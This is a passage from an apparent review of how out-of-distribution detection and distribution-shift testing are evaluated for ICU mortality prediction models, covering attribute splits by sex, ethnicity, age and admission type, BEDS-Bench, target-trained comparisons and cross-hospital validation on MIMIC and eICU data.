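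Withholding one sex from training imitates applying a model developed on a mostly male population, such as military veterans, to women. In other settings, the test exaggerates the change that could occur, because women account for 45% of the MIMIC-III cohort and few ICUs would ever switch from treating only women to treating only men. The sexes also differ less in their measurements than most of the other groups do, so a detector may fail this test because there is little difference to detect.

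The case for ethnicity is stronger, because some ethnic groups are missing from many training sets. *Using machine learning methods to predict 28-day mortality*, a study of MIMIC-IV patients with a brain disorder caused by liver disease, warns that its results may not extend to groups such as Asians because most of its patients were White. *A Common Longitudinal Intensive Care Unit data Format (CLIF)* raises the concern that uneven performance among vulnerable populations could worsen inequities in critical care. Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran this test on eICU, training once on Caucasian patients and once on African American patients.

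However, ethnic groups overlap heavily in the measurements these models use. *Resolving the bias-precision paradox with stochastic causal representation learning for personalized medicine* (2026) gives first-day averages for intensive care patients by ethnicity. The table below compares the White and Hispanic groups, with standard deviations in brackets. The last column is the AUROC a detector would reach using each measurement alone if the values were normally distributed.

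| Measurement | White patients | Hispanic patients | AUROC from this measurement alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 84.8 (15.2) | 89.1 (16.3) | 58% |
| Mean blood pressure (mmHg) | 77.8 (10.5) | 82.9 (12.2) | 63% |
| Glucose (mg/dL) | 137.1 (37.5) | 139.4 (43.1) | 52% |

No single vital sign in the table shows which group a patient belongs to, though a detector could do better by combining measurements. The same paper builds a harder test by splitting patients by ethnicity and then keeping only those with certain broad categories of disease, such as cardiovascular ones. Another weakness is that the recorded category may be uninformative. In the MIMIC-IV data used in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026), 42% of urgent admissions have their ethnicity listed as "other", compared with 14% of emergency admissions. The populations seem unlikely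 to differ this much, so part of the gap may come from how staff fill in the form.

Splitting by admission type imitates a change in referrals. Meijerink and colleagues give the example of a new procedure that sends patients to intensive care after a type of surgery that previously sent them to another ward. Admission type probably produces larger differences than sex or ethnicity. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* treats elective, emergency and urgent admissions as independent data sources because the patients' circumstances differ so much. Splitting by admission type also changes the ethnic mix, since Black patients account for 9.9% of the emergency admissions and 4.5% of the elective ones.

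Splitting by first care unit imitates a hospital that builds a model in one unit and then uses it in another, which is plausible. However, both care unit and admission type partly record clinical decisions, which weakens the argument for calling them fixed. They don't change during a stay, but someone chose them based on the patient's illness, the hospital's rules or perhaps the number of free beds. *In-Hospital Mortality Prediction among Intensive Care Unit Patients with Acute Ischemic Stroke* points out that some stroke patients enter intensive care only because local protocol requires monitoring after a clot-dissolving drug. If the hospital dropped that protocol, the unit would lose its mildest stroke patients, but its name in the database would stay the same. Units may also monitor patients differently, so a care-unit split does not keep recording practices as constant as an age split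 does.

### The first experiments

Ruhe and colleagues tested a Bayesian neural network, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value. It samples the weights many times, averages the resulting risks to make a prediction, and uses their variance as its measure of uncertainty. They set aside 7,821 newborns from MIMIC-III and trained the network on the other patients. Its uncertainty was about 230% higher for the newborns on average. In a second test, they withheld an ethnic minority because earlier research had found that African American patients responded differently to heart-failure treatment, and uncertainty rose by 130%.

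They concluded that uncertainty reliably identifies such patients, but these averages are weak evidence of that. The average would also rise by 130% if uncertainty were 14 times as high for 10% of a group and unchanged for the rest. A detector would then still miss most of the group.

Meijerink and colleagues therefore measured detection AUROC. They compared three methods based on mortality models with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each row of data and tries to reconstruct it. A large reconstruction error marked a patient as novel. The autoencoder scored above 50% for every withheld group, while the mortality models scored close to 50% for most groups. The mortality models' uncertainty was higher for emergency patients than for ordinary test patients, and lower for elective patients.

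Meijerink and colleagues also checked how well each model predicted deaths in the group left out of its training data. Predictions were relatively poor for emergency patients and very good for elective ones, so uncertainty roughly followed performance. They considered this link probably the most important property, even though the mortality models were poor at detecting new groups.

This result depends on the measure of uncertainty, which was the entropy of the prediction. Entropy is highest at a predicted risk of 50% and falls towards zero as the risk approaches 0% or 100%, so a group can seem uncertain simply because many of its patients have middling risks. In this cohort, 14.8% of emergency patients and 3.4% of elective patients died, so the groups would probably have differed in entropy even if the training data had represented both equally well.

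### The larger test by Ulmer and colleagues

Later in 2020, Ulmer and colleagues extended these tests to more methods and a second database. Medical professionals helped them choose patient groups by age (newborns, in MIMIC-III only), ethnicity, sex, admission type and four diagnoses: kidney failure, epilepsy, hypertension with complications, and thyroid disorders. After checking with Welch's t-tests that each group differed, they compared ten models from four families.

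| Family | Models | What counts as a sign of novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Single models | Logistic regression, a neural network, and a neural network with recalibrated risks | A predicted risk close to 50% |
| Bayesian models | Monte Carlo dropout, Bayes-by-backprop | Uncertainty or disagreement across sampled versions of one network |
| Ensembles | Plain, bootstrapped and anchored | Uncertainty or disagreement across separately trained networks |
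| Density models | Probabilistic principal component analysis, an autoencoder | A row that is improbable or hard to reconstruct |

For the Bayesian models and the ensembles, they tried several ways to turn many predictions into one novelty score. Let K be the number of predictions for a patient, p_k the k-th predicted risk and p̄ the average. Entropy and mutual information are then:

H(p) = −p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

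MI = H(p̄) − (1/K) · Σ_k H(p_k)

Suppose two networks both predict a 50% risk for one patient, while for another patient one predicts 10% and the other 90%. The average prediction is 50% for both patients, so its entropy is 1 bit for both. The mutual information is 0 bits for the first patient and about 0.53 bits for the second. The first patient's outcome may really be that uncertain. The networks' disagreement about the second suggests that the training data did not determine what to predict for such a patient, which is closer to what a detector should look for.

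All the mortality models except Bayes-by-backprop predicted deaths well on ordinary test patients, with AUROCs of 82% to 85%. Bayes-by-backprop reached 63% on MIMIC-III and 61% on eICU. The mortality models' detection of out-of-distribution groups was generally near chance, and only newborns stood out from the ordinary test patients. The density models also had trouble with many groups but did not fail as badly.

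The table lists the MIMIC-III groups with the most informative differences. The death rates come from Meijerink and colleagues, who used the same cohort. The last column is for the recalibrated neural network, which scored 85% on the whole cohort.

| Withheld group | Size relative to the cohort | Death rate | Features that differ | Prediction AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborns | 14.6% | n/a | 69.9% | 34% |
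| Elective admissions | 13.4% | 3.4% | 64.5% | 88% |
| Emergency or urgent admissions | 86.6% | 14.8% | 59.4% | 74% |
| Kidney failure | 20.2% | 21.7% | 57.1% | 78% |
| Black patients | 9.5% | 9.2% | 50.5% | 85% |
| White patients | 71.2% | 12.9% | 33.0% | 83% |
| Men | 55.0% | 13.0% | 29.9% | 85% |

The number of features that differ from the training patients doesn't seem to fully explain which groups the models detected. In MIMIC-III, they detected only newborns, the group with the most differing features. But elective patients in eICU differed in even more features (81%), and the models failed to detect them. When Ulmer and colleagues plotted these elective patients, they were scattered among the others. The researchers suggest that it matters which features differ as well as how many. The eICU percentages are probably also inflated, because they come from t-tests and eICU is the larger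 dataset.

The detectors also caused some of the failures. When Ulmer and colleagues multiplied a random feature by up to 10,000, most of the mortality models gave more confident predictions, and detection fell well below chance. Meijerink and colleagues had seen the same behaviour and explain it using the example of a body temperature of 100 °C. A model that has learned to link temperature with risk will predict an extreme risk for this patient, and an extreme prediction has low entropy. The density models did detect corrupted values, so their poor detection of patient groups is better evidence that those groups are hard to tell apart.

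### Changing the database and withholding emergency patients

Ulmer and colleagues also treated each database as OOD for models trained on the other. The density models detected the change best, which is unsurprising because the two databases overlapped little when plotted. Among the mortality models, Bayes-by-backprop and the anchored ensemble had some success detecting eICU patients as OOD after training on MIMIC-III, but neither succeeded when trained on eICU and tested on MIMIC-III. Ulmer and colleagues therefore attributed the success to quirks of the training data.

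Despite the large difference between the databases, a neural network trained on either one ranked patients from the other slightly better (87%) than test patients from its own (84% to 85%). A detector that flagged every patient from the new hospital would have scored perfectly in this test, but it would have warned doctors about predictions that ranked patients as well as those for the original hospital. This supports also testing on attribute splits. However, the result covers only ranking, not calibration, and Ulmer and colleagues acknowledge that other models have failed to transfer between hospitals.

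Emergency admissions in MIMIC-III showed the opposite pattern. Models trained without them were barely better than chance at recognising them as new, and for most models the prediction AUROC fell to between 71% and 74%. Ulmer and colleagues' main warning is that a hospital in this position would get poor predictions with no sign that anything was wrong. Meijerink and colleagues had found emergency patients the easiest group to detect in the same cohort, but they used 17 clinical variables instead of 14 and gave deaths extra weight during training. Detection of this group therefore seems to depend on fairly ordinary modelling choices.

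The reason the predictions got worse is less clear. The group sizes and death rates largely rule out the possibility that emergency patients are simply harder to rank. If every patient who died is paired with every patient who survived, about 82% of the pairs consist of two emergency patients. A network trained on the whole cohort ordered 85% of all pairs correctly. Even if it made no mistakes on the remaining 18% of pairs, it must have ordered at least about 81% of the emergency pairs correctly.

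The size of the training set is a more serious concern. Emergency patients account for 87% of the cohort, so withholding them leaves only 2,840 elective stays. The models were trained on 70% of those, or about 2,000 stays with fewer than 70 deaths. Any model trained on so few deaths might do badly on any group of patients. In eICU, where the emergency group was only 2.8% of the size of the training set, the recalibrated network still scored 82% on that group. This is consistent with the small training set explaining the poor results, although the two databases evidently apply the emergency label to very different shares of their patients.

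*CURE-OOD* (2026), a benchmark for predicting survival from medical scans, avoids the problem by always training on the larger group. For example, it trains on 1,614 scans with 2 mm slices and withholds 752 with 2.5 mm slices. In MIMIC-III, this rule would mean training on emergency patients and withholding elective ones, for whom the models predicted deaths very well. Another solution is to keep the emergency test but add a target-trained model, which is trained on the withheld group for comparison. If a model trained on 2,000 emergency stays with 70 deaths also scored about 74% on other emergency patients, the small training set would explain the drop. If it scored close to 81%, the drop would mostly come from the difference between elective and emergency patients.

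## The case for counting a group as out-of-distribution only if the model fails on it

Women are out-of-distribution (OOD) for a mortality model trained only on men. If that model predicts deaths among women as well as among men, a detector that cannot tell the two groups apart has missed nothing useful to a doctor. Avati and colleagues take this view, and object to Ulmer and colleagues counting undetected patient groups as failures of the detector. They argue that a model should be less confident about a group only when it predicts worse for that group.

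If a group counted as out-of-distribution whether or not the model failed on it, a perfect detector would flag every woman at a hospital whose model was trained only on men. With patients like those in MIMIC-III, nearly half of the predictions would carry a warning. If the predictions for women were as good as those for men, staff would probably learn to ignore the warnings.

### Novelty and error

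Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, make the same argument about neural networks in general. They are concerned with runtime monitors, which check each input and reject those on which the network cannot be trusted. They define the scope of a network f as the set of inputs it gets right:

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

Here f(x) is the network's answer and Ω(x) is the true one. A perfect monitor accepts everything in D_f and rejects everything else. A perfect OOD detector accepts only inputs from the training distribution, and all of them, so when used as a monitor it wrongly rejects unfamiliar inputs that the network handles well and wrongly accepts familiar inputs that the network gets wrong.

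The point at which data becomes unfamiliar is also unclear. When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 images in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%, and no step is an obvious boundary. They then tested six monitors in 54 combinations of dataset and network. Very good OOD detection could give a false impression of safety, and comparing monitors by this measure did not identify the one that caught the most errors.

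The definition of D_f does not carry over directly to mortality models because they output a risk, and a predicted risk of 20% isn't wrong just because the patient survives. Guérin and colleagues also mention calling a set of inputs OOD if accuracy on that set falls below a chosen threshold, which suits patient data better. For patient groups, AUROC or calibration error can replace accuracy. Someone still has to choose the measure and the threshold, and the same group can count as OOD under one measure but not the other.

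Under this definition, whether a group is OOD depends on the model. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) takes a similar approach to single inputs. It calls "out-of-distribution" a misnomer because it is generally unclear which distribution to check an input against, and it makes the label depend on the whole training setup, including the data, architecture and optimiser. The same patients can therefore be OOD for one algorithm and acceptable for another. When Avati and colleagues trained models on American adults and tested them on Chinese children, a Gaussian process (which predicts from a patient's similarity to the training patients) reached an AUROC of 68.5%, compared with 30.7% for a standard neural network.

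### BEDS-Bench

BEDS-Bench, a benchmark by Avati and colleagues, combines MIMIC-III with PICDB, a database of 13,450 intensive-care stays at a children's hospital in Zhejiang, China. To match the two, the researchers translated Chinese diagnosis codes into the American system, extracted drug codes from text descriptions, and kept only laboratory tests that had a shared international code. They also had to drop most of the bedside detail in MIMIC-III, because it has 6,646 types of charted event and PICDB has 19.

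They divided the patients in three ways:

- adults, newborns and the Chinese children
- men and women in MIMIC-III
- five age bands in MIMIC-III, from 15–50 to over 80

Within each division, every training set was cut to the size of the smallest one, so no model had an advantage from extra data. The models predicted death in hospital, a remaining stay of more than three days, and one of more than seven days.

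The seven algorithms were logistic regression, a Gaussian process, two kinds of forest, a standard neural network, a Bayesian recurrent network that reads events in order, and SNGP, a network designed to keep unfamiliar patients far from familiar ones in its internal representation. All but the recurrent network received a yes/no column for each code in the training data, plus age and fluid volumes, so they learned largely from which tests, drugs and diagnoses were recorded, and much less from measured values.

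For sex, the benchmark allows a direct comparison with a target-trained model. The table shows how well each algorithm predicted deaths among women.

| Algorithm | Trained on men | Trained on women | Detection AUROC, men → women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 78.1% | 77.9% | 49.6% |
| Gaussian process | 78.8% | 78.8% | 49.8% |
| Random forest | 82.3% | 81.6% | 49.2% |
| Mondrian forest | 71.8% | 72.7% | 49.3% |
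| Standard neural network | 77.1% | 76.5% | 49.4% |
| Bayesian recurrent network | 80.9% | 79.7% | 49.4% |
| SNGP | 75.1% | 76.6% | 49.6% |

Training on women brought no consistent benefit. The logistic regression trained on men did slightly better on women (78.1%) than on men (76.5%), with almost the same calibration error. None of the algorithms detected the women as out-of-distribution, but these results suggest that detecting them was unnecessary.

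The group sizes show that the split by sex includes newborns, who make up 17% of the patients and have a death rate of 0.5%. This inflates all of these scores, because nearly a fifth of the comparisons behind each AUROC pair an adult who died with a newborn who survived, and a model trained on either sex can easily rank such a pair. The benchmark could therefore miss a modest problem among adult women, although there is no sign of one.

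Age gave a very different result. The next table follows the logistic regression trained on patients aged 15 to 50.

| Test patients | Death rate | Prediction AUROC | Calibration error | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–50 (ID) | 7.2% | 76.7% | 12.2% | n/a |
| 50–60 | 9.7% | 75.7% | 14.3% | 54.5% |
| 60–70 | 11.9% | 71.1% | 16.4% | 56.3% |
| 70–80 | 14.6% | 66.1% | 19.0% | 60.3% |
| Over 80 | 19.9% | 61.1% | 25.5% | 71.3% |

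Both measures of predictive performance got steadily worse with age while uncertainty rose, which looks like the behaviour Avati and colleagues want. The recurrent network did not behave this way. Its AUROC fell from 77.5% to 66.7% for the over-80s, but its detection AUROC was 48.8%, no better than chance, so a doctor would have had no warning. This is a failure on the performance-based view as well.

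Even the logistic regression's apparent success is doubtful. When the same type of model predicted whether a patient would stay more than three further days, its AUROC fell from 72.2% to 55.8% for the over-80s. Yet its detection AUROC was 25.5%, which means it was usually more certain about these patients than about younger ones. The patients were just as old in both tasks, so the score cannot simply measure how unfamiliar they were.

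Avati and colleagues point to a likely reason. They measured uncertainty by entropy, as Meijerink and colleagues had. If 7% of patients die, a predicted risk of 40% has high entropy, but it is also far above the average risk. Older patients tend to have higher predicted risks, so the detector may be flagging patients who are likelier to die rather than patients who differ from the training data.

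The newborn results need more caution. Models trained on adults predicted newborn deaths with AUROCs from 12.2% to 94.6%, depending on the algorithm. But the test set held only a fifth of the 7,651 newborns, which at a death rate of 0.5% means about eight deaths, so a few unusual babies could change these figures a lot.

### Separating the cost of a shift from the difficulty of a group

The 15.6-point drop in the logistic regression's AUROC, from 76.7% to 61.1%, may not be due to age shift, because deaths among the over-80s may be hard to predict for any model, including one trained on them. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with real distribution shifts, gives a similar example of software that finds heads of wheat in photographs. A model trained in Europe may do badly in North America simply because the wheat there grows more densely and the heads are harder to pick out.

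Let A(S→T) be the prediction AUROC of a model trained on group S and tested on group T. The observed drop then splits into two parts:

A(S→S) − A(S→T) = [A(S→S) − A(T→T)] + [A(T→T) − A(S→T)]

The first bracket is the difference in difficulty between the groups. The second is the performance lost to the shift, which training on the new group would recover. For the logistic regressions in BEDS-Bench, this gives the following results in percentage points.

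| Training group → new group | Observed drop | Difference in difficulty | Cost of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men → women | −1.6 | −1.4 | −0.2 |
| Women → men | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Adults → children in China | 24.7 | −10.8 | 35.5 |
| Children in China → adults | 32.6 | 10.8 | 21.8 |
| Aged 15–50 → over 80 | 15.6 | unknown | unknown |

The observed drop in performance can understate or overstate the harm done by using a model on a different group. Deaths among the Chinese children were easier to predict than deaths among the adults, so the drop understated the harm done by using the adult model on the children. When the model trained on the children was tested on the adults, a third of the drop came from the adults' deaths being harder to predict.

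The last row is incomplete because Avati and colleagues report no results for a model trained on the over-80s. If such a model scored 63%, the shift would account for only about 2 of the 15.6 points, but if it scored 76%, the shift would account for nearly all of them. The comparison looks feasible, since BEDS-Bench has 7,449 patients over 80. *Identification of high-risk subgroups in very elderly intensive care unit patients* (de Rooij, Abu-Hanna and colleagues, 2007) describes an earlier mortality model developed using only patients aged 80 or older, with 6,867 patients from 21 Dutch units.

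Other studies give conflicting results on whether outcomes are harder to predict for older patients. In *Machine learning prediction of survival in centenarians after age 100*, a model for the oldest-old predicted death within a year with an AUROC of 74.5% at ages 85 to 89 and 67.3% at ages 100 to 105. Taniguchi and Siqueira (2019), in an abstract for the *Tenth International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine for Latin America*, found that a standard severity score was better at ranking Brazilian intensive-care patients under 80 than those over 80. *Predicting mortality in critically ill patients* reports the opposite trend, with an AUROC of 82% for patients under 50 and 88% for those over 65.

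A group may be harder to predict for two plausible reasons. First, the model may lack relevant information. *Factors that predict outcome of intensive care treatment in very elderly patients* points out that existing models leave out how well patients functioned, physically and mentally, before they entered intensive care. Second, patients in the group may have similar risks. Suppose half of a group has a true risk of 10% and the other half 30%. A model that predicted every patient's true risk exactly would still have an AUROC of only about 66%. With true risks of 5% and 60%, its AUROC would be about 81%.

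Statisticians use this fact to judge a model in a new population. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* describes two benchmarks for a model's AUROC. The first, a target-trained comparison, is the score after refitting the model to the new patients. The second is the score to expect in the new population if the model's predicted risks were all correct. The model fits the new patients poorly if its actual score is well below the second benchmark, whereas a low second benchmark means the patients are hard to rank by risk.

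*Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Rectal Cancer* applied a published model to 348 patients to predict whose tumours would disappear after treatment. The model scored 62% on ranking patients by their likelihood of response, compared with 78% in its original validation. Refitting the same six predictors to the local patients gave only 60%, after a correction for overfitting. The imported model therefore ranked patients no worse than the refitted one, but its predicted probabilities were less reliable because the predictors' effects were only about half as strong locally as it assumed.

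The comparison needs many labelled patients from the new group, which is a practical weakness. *WILDS* recommends a model trained on the new group in principle, but doesn't use one for any of its datasets because the new groups are too small to match the original training sets. Where possible, it trains on a mixture of old and new data instead. This is easier, but it may underestimate how well a model focused on the new group could perform.

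### Testing the hospitals that looked worst

In *Looking for Out-of-Distribution Environments in Multi-center Critical Care Data*, Spathis and Hyland (2022) applied the target-trained comparison to hospitals. They used the first 48 hours of data to predict death among 29,082 patients from 127 eICU hospitals, excluding hospitals with fewer than 50 stays.

They first searched for hospitals that might be OOD. They left out one hospital at a time, trained a neural network on all the others, and subtracted its AUROC at the left-out hospital from its AUROC on held-out patients from the training hospitals. The 20% of hospitals with the largest gaps became candidates. The 12 largest candidate hospitals formed the test group, and they used the other eight to choose model settings.

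They then compared three models on the same held-out patients from the 12 hospitals. The pooled model was trained on other hospitals, the target-trained model only on the 12, and the merged model on both. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Training patients | AUROC, all data | AUROC, equal training sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 17,962 | 71% (63–79%) | 68% (60–76%) |
| Merged | 20,337 | 72% (64–79%) | 69% (61–77%) |
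| Target-trained | 1,525 | 71% (64–78%) | 67% (59–74%) |

In the first set of results, the target-trained model matched the pooled one with less than a tenth of the data. This doesn't favour local training, because the pooled model was still no worse when each model had about 1,500 training patients. Records from these hospitals were therefore no more useful for predicting deaths there than records from elsewhere. Spathis and Hyland got much the same result with a smaller network, and again with different random starting points.

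These hospitals had looked OOD because the models did badly there. Ranking hospitals by the observed drop cannot separate unusual hospitals from those whose patients are hard to predict, and it also tends to pick out hospitals where the models scored badly by chance. Almost all the candidates had between 100 and 400 patients. At the overall death rate of about 11%, a hospital with 100 patients would have about 11 deaths, only some of them in the test set. Spathis and Hyland acknowledge that some of the lowest scores reflect the instability caused by such small numbers.

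The intervals are wide, at about 15 points each, so a shift that lowered the score by 3 or 4 points could easily go unnoticed. It would be better to resample the test patients many times and compare two models on each resample, as Spathis and Hyland suggest. An unusually difficult patient then affects both scores, and much of the noise cancels out of the difference.

The local training set is also small. At the same death rate, 1,525 patients include about 170 deaths, which is not many for a network with 780,000 adjustable weights. If the target-trained model is poor, comparing other models with it understates the harm caused by the shift. Cutting the other training sets to the same size makes the comparison fair, but only shows how the models compare when all of them are short of data. A hospital choosing between training on its own 1,500 patients and on a pool of 18,000 faces the unequal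 comparison, in which the models tied.

In the same paper, Spathis and Hyland also tested attribute splits. They sorted the patients into ten equal age bands and withheld the two oldest. The target-trained model did worse than the pooled one, so by this test the oldest patients were not OOD. The youngest band gave a similar result. They then split patients by both age and sex into 20 groups of about 1,500. For young women, the target-trained model scored 82% and the other two scored 81%, a difference they call marginal, and the intervals overlapped heavily. Old women showed no sign of being OOD.

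This is consistent with the steep decline in BEDS-Bench. Spathis and Hyland withheld only the oldest fifth, so their pooled model could learn from patients a few years younger, whereas the BEDS-Bench model was trained on nobody over 50. A model may predict well for 80-year-olds if it was trained on 70-year-olds but badly if it was trained only on 40-year-olds, so a result for "age" depends on where the researcher sets the cutoff.

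### A regional split without a gap

A year earlier, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) had met the same difficulty with regions in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*. They wanted to test training methods meant to handle new environments, so they needed an environment where ordinary training fails. They trained on eICU patients from the Midwest, West and Northeast and withheld the South, whose population looked the most distinctive. About 21% of its patients were African American, compared with 8% or fewer in each training region.

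The pooled model scored 87.9% in the South, the target-trained model 85.2% and the merged model 87.8%. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the South was probably not OOD, and that it would be unfair to judge the special training methods on it. The target-trained model's lower score may reflect its smaller training set, since the South has 10,827 patients and the three training regions have about 18,000.

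A visible demographic difference therefore did not measurably reduce the model's performance. But all these hospitals are American and contribute to one database, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would perform in another country or record system.

The comparison can detect a gap in performance. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on chest X-rays from American hospitals and tested them on X-rays from Spain. For pneumonia, the model trained on American X-rays scored 71.8%, while the one trained on Spanish X-rays scored 84.1%. Across eight X-ray findings, the scores were 86.2% and 89.4%.

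The researchers had to create a failure in eICU artificially. In one experiment, they added a column that agreed with the outcome for about 90% of the training patients but only 10% of the Southern patients. The pooled model relied on this column, and its AUROC in the South fell to 30.5%.

Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues is directly relevant to attribute splits. They selectively removed patients so that, of those remaining in the Midwestern sample, 80% of the men and 5% of the women had died. The other training regions had smaller differences in the same direction. In the Southern sample, 10% of the men and 50% of the women had died. The pooled model scored 76.6% in the South, compared with 88.6% for the target-trained model. When both models also received the patient's sex as an input, the gap widened, with the pooled model scoring 65.2% and the target-trained model 89.6%.

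Sex caused almost no trouble in BEDS-Bench, where only the mix of patients changed, but it caused a great deal here because the relationship between sex and death was reversed. Withholding one sex in an ordinary split does not create such a reversal. The reversal was also far more extreme than anything a hospital is likely to see, and Zhang and colleagues say that misleading patterns in real data are subtler and more complex.

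### Emergency patients and missing outcomes

Supporters of attribute splits can point to the emergency admissions in MIMIC-III. The models of Ulmer and colleagues predicted deaths relatively poorly for these patients and gave almost no warning. This is a silent failure even by the stricter standard, though nobody knows how much of it the shift caused without a model trained on emergency admissions for comparison. Researchers also could not have been sure beforehand that admission type would matter and sex would not. They have to withhold groups and measure performance to find out, so the performance-based view still needs attribute splits, but it changes which results count against a detector.

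A more serious reply is that doctors need to know today whether to trust a prediction, but a model's performance on a new group can't be measured until the patients' outcomes are known. Deaths in hospital are at least known by discharge, but measuring performance precisely takes many patients. Suppose a hospital has treated 450 patients from a new group, of whom 50 have died, and the model's AUROC is 80%. The 95% confidence interval would still extend roughly 8 points either way. By the time the hospital could confirm a moderate decline, doctors would have seen hundreds of doubtful predictions.

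Hospitals therefore tend to fall back on measuring changes in the data, even though such changes don't always harm the model's performance. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to monitor medical models, distinguishes benign shifts from harmful ones and finds that most research detects shifts without assessing their effect on performance. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026), tissue images from two new sites both differed greatly from the original images, but the model's AUROC fell substantially at only one site.

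Some researchers try to estimate the harm from a shift without waiting for outcomes. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes a monitor that tracks disagreement between models on the new patients and is meant to raise no alarm when a shift does no damage. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, reproduce the observed change in older data with known outcomes and measure the model's performance on that data. They treat population changes separately from data pipeline faults because either can cause the same change in the inputs.

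Both methods work from the inputs of the new patients, so neither can detect a pure concept shift.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same weaknesses. It argues that a detector should estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, and should not rely on the prediction model's uncertainty at all. Bayesian models and ensembles become worse at detecting such inputs as their training data grow, because the uncertainty they use as a signal shrinks. On this account, the detectors in BEDS-Bench failed to recognise women as out-of-distribution because they were unsuited to the task, whether or not a warning was needed.

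The two positions suit different situations. Once a hospital has evidence that the model works for women, warning about every woman would be a nuisance. A new group has no such evidence, and the fact that it is new may be the only information available. The uncertainty of the adult-trained logistic regression gave no warning about the Chinese children, but a check on age alone would have stopped those predictions before any outcome was known.

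## The case for testing on other hospitals and later years

The argument for testing on other hospitals and later years is that changes in equipment, record systems or treatment rules can harm a model's performance as much as a change of patients. Moving to another hospital changes many of these things together. Splitting one hospital's data by an attribute such as age changes the patients but keeps nearly everything else the same, so it can't show whether the model will work at a hospital where the patients are similar but the other conditions differ.

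Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, give three reasons to expect a model's performance to vary: patients differ between places, measurements differ between places, and both change over time. An attribute split tests only for some of the patient differences in the first reason.

### What changes between hospitals

The equipment used for a patient can help predict the outcome. Van Calster and colleagues describe a neural network that predicted hip fractures from X-rays with an AUROC of 78%. The AUROC fell to 67% when researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, sex and other personal characteristics. It fell to 52%, close to guessing, when they also matched on hospital variables such as the scanner model and the priority of the order. Much of the network's success therefore depended on how the hospital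 had handled each patient, and other hospitals may handle patients differently.

Units differ too. European laboratories often report creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, in a unit that gives numbers about 88 times as large as the usual American unit does.

Codes can change even within one hospital. The Boston hospital behind MIMIC replaced its record system in 2008, and the code for heart rate changed from 211 to 220045, as Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019) describe in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*. If a model has one column per code, the column for 211 is empty after the change. Measurements can also become much more frequent without a new system, as they did for one blood-pressure item in the same database in 2004.

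Treatment protocols affect which data a hospital records. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that requires certain tests whenever staff suspect sepsis. A model can learn to predict sepsis from whether those tests were done, and will then do badly at a hospital with a different protocol. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about drugs that raise blood pressure. The drugs should have this effect everywhere, but their association with death depends on how ill a patient must be before doctors prescribe them.

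Outcome rates differ as well. Rockenschaub and colleagues applied the same definitions to four databases, including HiRID, which comes from a Swiss hospital.

| Database | Died in the ICU | Acute kidney injury | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmsterdamUMCdb | 15.8% | 18.6% | 4.2% |
| HiRID | 8.2% | 23.2% | 6.6% |
| eICU | 5.5% | 37.9% | 4.7% |
| MIMIC-IV | 7.3% | 41.7% | 5.6% |

Amsterdam has the highest death rate and the lowest rate of kidney injury, so the databases cannot simply be ranked from healthier to sicker patients. Rockenschaub and colleagues say the variation may reflect real differences between patients, differences in data quality, or both.

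### How matching the databases hides and creates differences

Before testing a model on a second database, researchers have to make the two databases comparable, and this work changes how different they look.

Applying the same inclusion rule to two databases can widen the gap between their death rates. In the figures from Sauer and colleagues, the ICU death rates of Amsterdam and eICU differ by 4.4 percentage points, but in the table above they differ by 10.3. Rockenschaub and colleagues predicted death after 24 hours in the ICU, which excluded patients who left sooner. Half of Amsterdam stays last 24 hours or less, while the median eICU stay is 42 hours. Only 10,535 of the 20,636 Amsterdam stays remained, and those patients were probably sicker than the ones excluded.

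Dropping a variable from a test can hide a gap between hospital databases. Pike (2026), in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, could not find a comparable definition of a ventilation episode in MIMIC and eICU, so removed ventilation from the shared inputs. Pike also removed the Glasgow Coma Scale, a score for level of consciousness, for similar reasons. Both decisions were sensible, but a test without these variables cannot show how well a model that relies on them would work on another database.

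Some researchers adjust patients' values before testing a model on another database. *STREAM* (2026), a system for tracking the condition of ICU patients, needed quantile alignment before its eICU model could run on MIMIC-IV. Quantile alignment gives each patient the value that holds the same rank in the other database. For example, if the median lactate, a sign of poor circulation, is 1.5 in one hospital and 2.0 in the other, a patient at 2.0 in the second hospital gets a value of 1.5. This corrects an error if the laboratories' equipment caused the difference, but it removes a real difference from the model's input if the second hospital's patients were sicker.

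The definition of the outcome may have to change too. Londschien and colleagues normally counted a patient as free of circulatory failure only if staff had measured both a normal blood pressure and a normal lactate. Two Chinese databases contain so few values for average blood pressure that almost no patients would have met this rule, so the researchers counted a missing blood pressure as normal in those databases. A model trained elsewhere therefore has to predict a slightly different outcome there, and the changed definition may cause part of any drop in its score.

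### A larger share of a group instead of a new group

An attribute split replaces one group entirely with another. Hospitals usually differ in the proportions of the same groups.

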